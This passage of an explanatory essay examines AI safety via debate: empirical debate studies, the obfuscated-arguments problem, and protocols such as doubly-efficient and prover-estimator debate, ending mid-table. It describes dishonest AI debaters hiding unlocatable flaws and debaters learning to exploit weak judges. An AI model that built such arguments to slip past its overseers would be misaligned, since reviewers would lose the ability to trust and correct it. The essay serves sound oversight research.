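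*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines when debate helps in such cases. One model writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The experimenters checked the judge's verdicts against test cases for the programming problems and answer grids for the puzzles. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct solutions and its performance on incorrect ones.

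Debate raised this score over consultancy by between 7 and 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. Much of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The gain appeared only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts from one of the pairs that showed no gain. The judge did its own checking in 67–82% of these verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one, because it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

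Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This makes sense for a program that fails on some input, because a capable critic can name the input and the judge can trace what happens. But it also means the tasks hardly used the part of debate that obfuscated arguments undermine, which is narrowing a disputed conclusion to a single step over many rounds. The paper says that the obfuscated-arguments concern "does not directly apply" to its set-up, and leaves open whether its findings extend to research ideas or experimental design.

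Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a collaborative alternative to debate. They gave two AI consultants difficult multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one consultant was right. In the debate condition, each consultant had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the two looked for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could change its answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

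The judge was right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 49.2% after debate, 57.0% after reading independent arguments from the two consultants, and 19.6% when working alone. However, the more accurate consultant in each pair averaged 64.6% with no discussion and no judge, so anyone who knew which consultant was better could have done slightly better overall by using its answers than by using collaboration. For one of the two pairs, collaboration was more accurate, at 67.6% against 64.9%. The judge also made few decisions of its own, since the consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every benchmark and the judge adopted the agreed answer in all but 2 of 607 cases, including those where that answer was wrong. With stronger judges, debate was slightly better than collaboration.

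Nobody assigned the wrong answers in this study or in the one on programming problems and grid puzzles, which brings both somewhat closer to the obfuscated-arguments problem. The mistaken consultant reached its answer by its own reasoning and presumably didn't know where the mistake was. But the other consultant had no independent way of knowing that the answer was false, whereas the honest debater in the original problem has one. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants aren't fundamentally dishonest. They excluded every question that both consultants got wrong, although shared errors are a real danger when one model reviews the work of a similar one.

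Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a pair of statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. The 507 human judgements are spread over five experiments, so the main comparison uses only some of them. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

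A 600-word exchange can correct a misconception, but it can't contain a tree of 30 nodes, let alone one that is less than half expanded. The dishonest debater in this study was defending a false statement about the world, so the honest one could answer with the relevant fact. Even so, 57.6% is not far above chance. Such short debates also reveal other weaknesses of human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), changing only how one side presented its case shifted verdicts about detective stories by 8.6 percentage points.

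### Why these studies could have missed the problem

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, have argued that the experiments since 2020 were underpowered in various ways and so couldn't detect obfuscated arguments. They think this has held back detailed empirical work on the problem, since researchers have no reason to investigate further when a study can't detect it.

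Sample size is part of the reason an experiment could miss obfuscated arguments. If 5% of the debates about science-fiction stories had contained one, and judges had got half of those debates wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than two points. The margin of error for 154 debates is about six points in either direction. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect rare failures, even disastrous ones.

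The choice of tasks matters more than the sample size, because a larger sample of the same stories would still have given the dishonest debater little opportunity to hide a flaw. To detect the problem, an experiment needs long arguments with a flaw that the honest debater can't locate, and dishonest debaters who have practised building such arguments. The student debaters in Michael and colleagues' study were experienced at arguing but hadn't trained at building this kind of argument. The AI debaters in the later studies followed instructions and had no training for the purpose.

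Training could give debaters the practice they lack. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters in 2026 by rewarding them for convincing a weaker model, and found that accuracy on mathematical problems rose but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A judge falling for tricks is a different problem from a flaw that nobody can find, but an experimenter who sees only that the judge was wrong may confuse the two. To tell them apart, the experimenter would also need a record of whether the honest side had located the error.

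Barnes favours experiments in which well-informed, well-trained judges engage deeply with each case, and which test whether the procedure reaches the right answer with very high reliability. Most studies instead test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Significance requires many cases, so each case gets few resources and is therefore shallow. Judge accuracy of 84% with debate, against a baseline of 74%, counts as a success by that standard, although the judge is still wrong in about one debate in six. The institute's researchers agree that a high standard set the 2020 debates apart from some of the later ones.

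They also say they hope to see more experiments with people, and datasets that probe obfuscated arguments directly. One idea for a dataset is to ask whether a particular mathematics textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with only the debaters able to see the book's proof. A dishonest debater may offer a correct proof that isn't the one in the book, so the judge has to decide which proof is more natural, and the honest debater has to support an opinion about mathematical taste. Such debates would test whether sturdy arguments exist for claims of this kind, which the multiple-choice benchmarks don't test.

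As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a dataset or human study designed specifically to test whether equally able opponents can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The simplest study would follow a request made in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post. It would give physicists a mix of honest and obfuscated argument trees that they had no part in writing, and measure how many flaws they find and how long they take.

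### What carries over to judging research

Somebody who has to assess a long AI-written analysis is much like the judge who hasn't read the story, because they can't read everything and depend on what others choose to quote. If the analysis drops a group of patients and mentions this only in an appendix, a second AI system that has read the appendix can quote the sentence. Michael and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect this to help, and they think it promising that judges did well after seeing so little of the source. The result applies to errors and omissions that a careful reader would recognise.

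The accuracy figures themselves don't apply to reviewing research. In nearly all these experiments the judge chose between two answers and knew that one was right, so any argument against one answer supported the other. A reviewer of research usually has a single conclusion and must decide whether the work establishes it. As the water-pump example showed, an argument can fail even when its conclusion is true. The reviewer must also decide how to respond to an opponent who sincerely says there is probably an error somewhere. None of the studies since 2020 measured how judges respond to that.

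The condition proposed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is easier to use. Before relying on an AI critic, an organisation can take work whose quality it already knows, check that the critic sorts good from bad better than the reviewers do alone, and see whether the reviewers test its objections or merely repeat them. For research, though, such a test set will mostly contain errors that somebody has already found. A critic could score very well on it and still fail to catch an error that nobody can locate. Some cases could therefore come from studies whose conclusions were overturned by later evidence, even though no one found the faulty step in the original argument, which is the situation Barnes and Christiano described.

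Agreement between AI reviewers also deserves some suspicion. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a weak judge accepted nearly everything the two consultants agreed on, and when they agreed on a wrong answer, the judge had no dispute to examine. Answer keys revealed those cases afterwards, but a new piece of research has no answer key.

Barnes told Filan that a debate transcript is convincing only if the judge can trust the opponent to have challenged any false claim. Experiments now give some idea of how much trust is reasonable when the debate is about a short story or a program that can be run on test inputs. For a long research argument, the judge would need to know how often a capable opponent finds a flaw when there is one, and nobody has measured this.

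## Why longer arguments are harder to check

Arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates how an argument's length affects both the opponent and the judge. In a longer argument, a single flaw is harder to find by chance, each step has to be more certain, and a critic raises more false alarms. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Finding a flaw by random checks

The logic example with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 leaves at random finds the false one 4.9% of the time (50 / 1,024), and would have to check 973 to find it 95% of the time. If a fifth of the leaves were false instead, 20 random checks would find at least one false leaf about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99).

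Even in an argument with a million leaves, 20 random checks will very likely find a false leaf if a fifth of the leaves are false. If only one leaf is false, 50 random checks have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding it.

Random checks are therefore useful when a conclusion can be false only if many of its leaves are false. Suppose an author claims that 66 of 99 papers support some assumption, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the author's 66 don't. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't, as Li and colleagues calculate, and ten different picks raise this to about 96%. But if the author claims only 50 papers, as few as one may be bad, and a random pick then has only a one-in-fifty chance of being that paper. Li and colleagues base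 their debate rules on this contrast, and prove that no rules can do substantially better if they use human judgement only for yes-or-no answers.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use the same contrast to check work without an opponent, because they doubt that one can count on having two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. They call a computation robust if a small fraction of wrong answers going into it can't change its result. If 1% of the answers being wrong is never enough to change the result, a false result must rest on more than 1% wrong answers, and 300 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time, however many answers there are. The author must not be able to change the answers after learning which ones the judge will check, so in the general version of the procedure the author first commits to them by sending checksums, which are short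 numbers calculated from the answers.

If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless raters, but it helps little with a long argument in which every step must hold. With 1,000 necessary steps and five raters per step, three wrong answers out of 5,000 (0.06%) are enough to overturn the result if they are about the same step.

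### How sure each step has to be

A judge who can't check every step of an argument has to trust the unchecked ones. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, each 99% likely to be right, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge needs to be about 99.9% sure of each step. With 1,000 steps, that rises to about 99.99%.

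Justifying that much confidence takes a long track record. A judge who has verified 3,000 similar steps and found no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. To show that the rate is below about 1%, 300 steps would be enough.

The 37% figure also assumes that errors are independent. If all the steps rely on the same measuring instrument, they may all be right or all wrong, and the chance that the whole argument is right could be as high as 99%. In an obfuscated argument, an error in one step rules out errors in the others. If exactly one of the 100 steps is false and nobody knows which, each step is still 99% likely to be right, but the chance that all of them are right is zero. So a judge who knows only that each step is 99% likely to be right can't rule out any probability from 0% to 99% that the whole argument is right.

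The way the steps fit together also matters. A single chain of thirty steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, has a 74% chance of being sound. If the same thirty steps form three separate ten-step arguments, any one of which would establish the conclusion, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.9%. Barnes later suggested that her honest debaters should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. This suggestion is important for that reason, although such lines don't exist for every true conclusion.

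### False alarms

Critics also flag sound steps. Suppose an argument has one flawed step, and a critic flags flawed steps 80% of the time and sound steps 2% of the time. If the argument has 200 steps, the critic flags about four sound steps on average, so a flagged step is the flaw only about one time in six. The table shows how this changes with length.

| Steps in the argument | Sound steps flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged step is the real flaw |
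|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 68% |
| 200 | 4 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

The judge can't learn much from the number of flags either. A 200-step argument gets 4.8 flags on average if it has one flaw and 4 if it has none. A judge who rejected any argument with a flag would reject 98% of the flawless ones.

If the judge can settle each flag by looking at the step, the critic is still very useful, because the judge checks five steps instead of 200. Problems arise when the judge can't settle the flags, or when the critic is no more likely to flag the flawed step than a sound one. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument is in the second situation, so each flag it raises in a 200-step argument has a 1 in 200 chance of being right, the same as a random guess.

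### Stalling

A dishonest debater can also raise objections just to use up time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this with a simplified debate in which the world is a long list of facts. Both debaters know every fact and take turns revealing one. They can't lie, and the judge draws the right conclusion from whatever they reveal but will hear only a fixed number of facts.

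In their stalling example, the true answer has an unlikely problem, and that problem has an equally unlikely fix. The two cancel out, so at first they don't affect the judge's view. When the dishonest debater reveals that the problem is real, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. The dishonest debater can do this once for every such problem. In a stronger version, each problem takes several facts to explain away, so the honest debater needs several turns to answer one turn of stalling.

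Suppose now that the water pump will pay for itself in time. An opponent might point out that surges in the town's power supply destroy new motors, and the honest adviser would have to reply that this model has a surge protector. If each side has ten turns and the adviser needs four for the main case, seven such objections are enough to stop the adviser from finishing.

Conjunctive claims have a similar weakness in the model. To show that twelve conditions all hold, a debater needs twelve turns, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the number of facts the answer depends on exceeds each debater's number of turns by even one, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

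More turns would solve both problems, because the honest debater knows every fix and every condition. They would solve obfuscation only if there were enough of them to search most of the argument. Kovařík and Carey also suggest a general test, which is that a debate probably isn't tracking the truth if its result depends heavily on who speaks last.

### When length costs the judge almost nothing

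A judge can handle a very long piece of work if a person could check any single step and an opponent can find the wrong one. These effects therefore don't necessarily mean that judges should insist on short reports.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a procedure for checking a long argument. One AI system does the work and writes down every step. A second system reads this record and names one step that it considers wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier steps it uses. If the step follows from them, the first system wins; otherwise, the second does.

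An honest author is safe because every step will pass, whichever one the critic names. Correct steps can't lead from the right starting point to a false result, so a record that ends in a false result must contain at least one step that doesn't follow. The critic finds that step by redoing the work once and comparing each entry with its own, predicting what a person would say wherever a step calls for human judgement. Even a dishonest author with unlimited computing power can't prevent this.

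If the work takes T steps, an honest system on either side needs about T log T operations, where the extra factor of log T covers keeping track of its place. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, whether T is a thousand or a billion. This is why the procedure is called doubly efficient: both the honest system's work and the judge's stay manageable. (With a formal proof, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to find the wrong one.)

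The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (single yes-or-no entries) that a judge has to look up. For a calculation with a million elementary operations, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the operation the critic disputes, since 2^20 is about a million, and the other three are that operation's two inputs and its claimed output. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's size for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. However, they assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether the result holds when that power is limited.

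The judge's reading time is therefore not the bottleneck. The opponent has to find the wrong step, and the procedure makes this easy by requiring a record the opponent can check from beginning to end.

### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a step is sound, so the 2023 paper also has a version for uncertain judgements. Its example is a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. The author leaves one out and predicts that 75% of human raters would find such a flaw in it. If the critic objects, raters judge that study, and the author wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

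Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long piece of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a number K. The probability of the final answer can move by less than K times the largest error in any single prediction. If K is 5 and no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the final probability is off by less than five points. The number of ratings the judge needs grows with K², so the procedure saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

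A long conjunctive argument fails this condition. If an argument has 100 necessary steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument is about 90% likely to be right. If each step is only 99.8% likely to be right, that figure drops to 82%. An error of 0.1 percentage points per step therefore changes the result by almost nine points, so K is at least 86. K² is then at least about 7,400, far more than the 100 steps the judge hoped to avoid checking.

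The theorem describes how the required work grows and isn't an estimate of the work a real review would take. Followed literally, the published rules require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even when K is 1.

### Steps that only the AI system can take

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the AI systems can write out the whole argument in steps that people can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a key requirement, and limitation". An AI system may reach its result in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the argument, for instance by recognising a pattern learned from a huge number of examples. Each step may have a justification that people can check, but it could be very long.

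If the system's reasoning takes *t* steps, and each step takes another *t* steps to spell out for a person, the full record has *t*² steps. For *t* = 1,000 this is a million, and for *t* = 10,000 it is a hundred million.

In theory, the gap has a limit. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists widely believe that any ordinary kind of computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so *t* steps become at most some fixed power of *t*. But that power could be 100, in which case ten steps would become 10^100, more than anyone could ever write down.

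Recursion seems to avoid the need to write out every step. The author writes only the 1,000 top-level steps, and the critic disputes one. The author then expands that step into 1,000 smaller steps that a human can check, the critic disputes one of these, and the judge checks it. The author has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With *k* levels of 1,000 steps, the author writes 1,000*k* steps instead of 1,000^*k*, so the reduction grows with each added level.

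This works as long as the critic can tell which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong. In the original procedure it always could, because a human could check every step and the critic could predict the verdict. Now the author can fill its record with questions that neither system can answer. The truthful answer to each is "don't know", but the author writes "yes" or "no" and arranges the record so that only one answer is wrong. Alice's intervals in the factoring example are claims of this kind.

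A critic who picks one of the 1,000 steps at random has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the flawed one. To be certain of finding it, the critic would have to make the author spell out all 1,000, which brings the total back to a million. Recursion saves effort by leaving most of the argument unwritten, so the flaw in an obfuscated argument can be in any of the unwritten parts.

### What the original theorem assumed

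The theorem behind the original debate proposal avoids this difficulty because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P on its own. If one AI system also gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can decide the questions in NP, a class that seems to be much larger.

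Adding a second system that looks for replies to the first system's arguments lets the judge decide more questions, and each extra round of replies extends the range further. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, and both sides play perfectly, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Examples include perfect play in a game of Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

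Irving and colleagues also argued that a long argument doesn't need a long debate. Alice and Bob could settle a dispute about a million-step simulation by repeated halving, as they did with the prime count. But Bob has to know the correct state at each midpoint. He can find it if he is able to rerun the simulation, but only a debater with unlimited computing power could rerun an exponential number of steps.

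Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and didn't expect practical machine-learning systems to solve all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later added cross-examination, which extends the theoretical result to NEXP, a class thought to be larger, but again only for debaters with unlimited computing power. They had hoped that real AI systems would have clever internal representations that let them navigate arguments too large to write out. After the physics debates, they called this hope overly optimistic.

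They think that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with their own resources. In complexity theory terms, polynomial-time debaters can support only conclusions in MA. This is the class of claims with a polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time checker, possibly using random choices, could verify.

The arguments that AI systems can write and check in full still include many that are far too long for a person to read. Doubly-efficient debate applies to problems of this kind, and it reduces the human part of the checking to a few steps where judgements are stable enough. Limiting debate to these problems means giving up the hope of trusting arguments that are too large for anyone, including the AI systems, to go through.

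### Testing the author on related problems

Recursion fails because the author can claim to know things it doesn't. Bob's idea from the factoring example, questioning a fresh copy of Alice, could make recursive debate work in more cases. Whenever the author breaks a problem into subproblems, the critic would be allowed to test a fresh copy of the author on related subproblems whose answers only the critic knows.

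For the pump without a meter, the honest adviser could collect records from ten towns whose old pumps had meters, hide the readings, and ask a fresh copy of the dishonest adviser whether each pump used more than 90,000 kilowatt-hours. If the copy had to answer and guessed with even odds each time, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. A few wrong answers would show the judge that the adviser can't reliably infer consumption from this kind of evidence.

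The critic needs a supply of suitable questions. These are easy to produce when the critic can choose the answer first and build the question from it, as Bob does when he multiplies two primes. The hash-function puzzles mentioned earlier can't be built this way because they require an output fixed in advance, but the critic could build similar ones by choosing an input, computing the output and asking for an input that gives it. Most research questions can't be built from a chosen answer, because a critic can't decide that a drug works and then produce a real trial to match. The critic might instead be able to use old studies with well-established answers, if the author doesn't recognise them.

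Even with a good supply of questions, a fresh copy that answers "I don't know" still proves nothing unless the two questions are about equally hard. Questions that look similar can differ much in difficulty. Computers can quickly find the shortest route between two points on a large road network, but no known method can quickly find the longest route that never visits a junction twice, so a system that fails at the second task may still be honest about the first.

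## Debate rules that do not require anyone to find the flaw

Two newer sets of debate rules assume that nobody may know where the flaw is. Under the first, the opponent only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Under the second, it picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the argument's structure. The rules' designers have proved that an honest opponent can beat an obfuscated argument under either set. Some true claims also lose under both.

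*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the code for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but it's hard to say where, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know either. The older rules would require a reviewer to point to a faulty line, while the new ones let the reviewer say that each line is probably fine but the function as a whole probably isn't.

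### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) defends an answer and Bob (the estimator) states probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the rules in July 2026. In the revised version:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice receives an opening reward with the probability Bob gave to her answer. If she says "true" and Bob says 70%, she has a 70% chance of receiving it.
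2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The organisers draw one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and work out whether the claim would be true in that case. They compare the result (1 for true, 0 for false) with Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice gains the difference if it is in the direction she named, and loses it if it is in the other direction.
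5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At a leaf, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's answer at the end counts most.

In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which subclaim to dispute, but now Alice does. To gain from errors in Bob's probabilities, she has to know which ones are wrong and whether they are too high or too low.

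### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. All ten must be true for the argument to work, but exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which one to dispute. If Alice split each disputed subclaim in the same way, he would have a one in a thousand chance of reaching the false subclaim after three levels.

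Under the new rules, Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0%, so Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% chance of being true.

Alice now has to choose a subclaim and bet against Bob's 90%. If she says that his figure is too low, she gains his error of 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says that it is too high.

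Alice can split the chosen subclaim into ten more, again with at most one false. Bob gave this subclaim a 10% chance of being false, so he gives each of its parts a 1% chance. He therefore says 99% for each, which is off by 0.01 if the part is true. At the third level he says 99.9%. His errors shrink tenfold at each level, and Alice can't predict their direction well enough to exploit them.

Bob has to specify how the errors are correlated. If he gave each of the ten subclaims an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 35% chance that all of them were true (0.9^10), even though he had given the main claim a 0% chance. Alice would say that his 0% was too low and gain 0.35 of that round's stake on average. Ten subclaims have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of true and false, and Bob needs a probability for each.

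### Stability

Bob can use the same probabilities against an honest Alice. Her argument can withstand them if small doubts about its subclaims create only a small doubt about its conclusion. Stability, written ρ, measures how much the doubt can grow. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, overturning the majority would require a quarter of those supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, to be flawed. In the worst case, a random quarter of the supporting studies fail together. Each supporting study then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If each study had at most a 5% chance of error, the conclusion would have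 at most a 20% chance of being wrong, however the errors were correlated.

If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, each of the 50 could have a 2% chance of being flawed even though the conclusion was certainly wrong. ρ is therefore 50, so an opponent would have to check all 50. The table gives other cases with 99 studies.

| Studies in support | Failures needed to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
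| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

In a conjunctive argument, ρ always equals the number of subclaims. If exactly one of *q* necessary subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each has a 1 in *q* chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is at least *q*. ρ can't be higher than *q*, because the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is never more than *q* times the largest individual chance.

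The 2025 version of this work defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. In that version, Bob gave a probability for each subclaim assuming he knew the answers to the earlier ones, and the definition limited changes in these conditional probabilities. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as co-authors.

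### Why the stakes grow

The stakes have to rise by a factor of ρ each round, because otherwise Bob could profit by retreating from a lie in small steps. If ρ is 4, the opening reward is 1 and there are three levels of splitting, the later stakes are 4, 16, 64 and 256.

If Alice's claim is true and she answers everything honestly, she gets the opening reward of 1 against an honest Bob and nothing after that. If Bob lies and gives the claim a probability of 0%, she doesn't get the opening reward. When she splits the claim, Bob can admit the truth about the subclaims. If he does, his new probabilities imply that the claim is true, so his original 0% was off by 1 and Alice gains 4.

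Bob can also keep lying. To stay consistent with his 0%, he must be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, since ρ is 4. Alice chooses that subclaim, and if Bob tells the truth in the next round, she gains 16 × 1/4 = 4. If he waits another round, he can reduce his error to 1/16, but the stake rises to 64, so Alice again gains 4. If he never tells the truth, the judge catches an error of 1/64 with 256 at stake, and Alice still gains 4. In each case, Bob loses 4 to save 1.

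Now suppose the stakes are the same but all ten of Alice's subclaims are necessary, so ρ is 10. Bob can use the probabilities from the hidden-flaw example (0%, 90%, 99% and 99.9%). Each is consistent with the one before, so Alice gains nothing until the judge confirms the leaf is true. She then gets 256 × 0.001 = 0.256, and Bob has saved 1 by lying.

Raising the stakes tenfold each round would fix this, because the last stake would be 10,000 and Alice would gain 10. But the opening reward would be 1/10,000 of the largest stake instead of 1/256, which would make the advantage of honesty much harder to detect in training. Bob gives the same probabilities whether Alice is honest or has hidden one false leaf, and the two debates can differ only if she happens to reach that leaf.

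### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem in the revised paper has two parts. The first, completeness, is that an honest Alice can average at least the opening reward against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. She must have a ρ-stable decomposition and know the answer to every subclaim that might come up. A small share of questions may be exceptions.

Soundness means that for every Alice there is a Bob who can limit her average reward to about the opening reward times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she lies on 30% of questions, she gets at most about 70% of the opening reward on average, compared with about 100% if she is honest. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose her reward, but it can't raise a lying Alice's average above this limit. The limit applies only to the average, so Alice may still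 do well with a lie about a particular question.

The amount of computation Bob needs is comparable to Alice's only when each claim splits into few subclaims. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), because he needs a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers to the *q* subclaims. For three subclaims this factor is 512, and for ten it is about a billion. For the majority of 99 studies it is about 10^89, so the argument that best illustrates stability has far too many subclaims for the protocol. A version with fewer studies could work. If a claim has three supporting studies, any two of which would be enough, and all three hold up, then ρ is 1.5.

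Bob's probabilities have to be accurate enough that Alice can't gain more from the remaining errors than from honesty, and this is harder when the opening reward is smaller relative to the final stake. The bound therefore also grows with ρ^(2*d*), where *d* is the number of levels in the tree. Checking every leaf would take *q*^*d* questions, so on a deep tree the proven bound can be lower than that only if ρ² is less than *q*.

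The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find Bob's strategy. The proof starts with Bob giving equal probability to every combination of answers and corrects him whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth. It shows that few corrections are needed, so a reasonably small Bob exists. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run". Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

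Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. If she planted the false subclaim, she can always choose a true one, say that Bob's 90% is too low, and gain. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob could have access to Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects she could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

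### A critic who picks at random

Li and colleagues published a second protocol in October 2026 that avoids several of these problems. It covers the same class of stable arguments, but Bob doesn't have to estimate anything:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her answers don't support the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
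3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. At a leaf, the judge answers the question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

To calculate the odds, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as he can while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. If Alice is lying, the subclaims she answered wrongly form such a set. So if all the weights add up to ρ, and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a wrong one.

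In the water pump example, suppose Alice's case rests on the price of the new pump and on three independent estimates of the old pump's consumption, any two of which would be enough. An error in the price alone could overturn the case, so Bob gives the price a weight of 1. Two of the estimates would have to be wrong together, so each gets a weight of 1/2. The weights total 2.5, so Bob questions the price 40% of the time and each estimate 20% of the time, which he can do without knowing anything about pumps. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim.

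Mathematicians call this smallest total the fractional block sensitivity. A "block" is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the fractional block sensitivity at the true answers equals ρ-stability.

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each individual claim. Alice always wins if she is honest and has a suitable decomposition, and if she lies, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever she knows or does. Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, so he doesn't need to match her knowledge or be trained against her.

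In the worst case, the calculation in step 2 requires Bob to consider a number of blocks that grows exponentially with *q*. For a majority vote, the calculation takes one line because all the supporting studies have equal weight.

The debaters also have to agree beforehand on how the subclaims combine, and a person has to be able to confirm that a split is valid. In the drug example, somebody has to decide whether a majority of studies is the right standard. If a long analysis combines evidence in an unusual way, Alice may lose because nobody can confirm that her subclaims would establish her conclusion.

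### Why conjunctive arguments save nothing

Repeating the debate about ρ^*d* times gives Bob a good chance of catching a lie. If every claim splits into ten and there are three levels (*d* = 3), the tree has 1,000 leaves. With ρ = 4, the chance of catching a lie in a single debate, 1/ρ^*d*, is 1/64. In a conjunctive argument, ρ is 10 and the chance is 1 in 1,000, no better than picking a leaf at random.

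| How ten subclaims support each claim | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are necessary | 10 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
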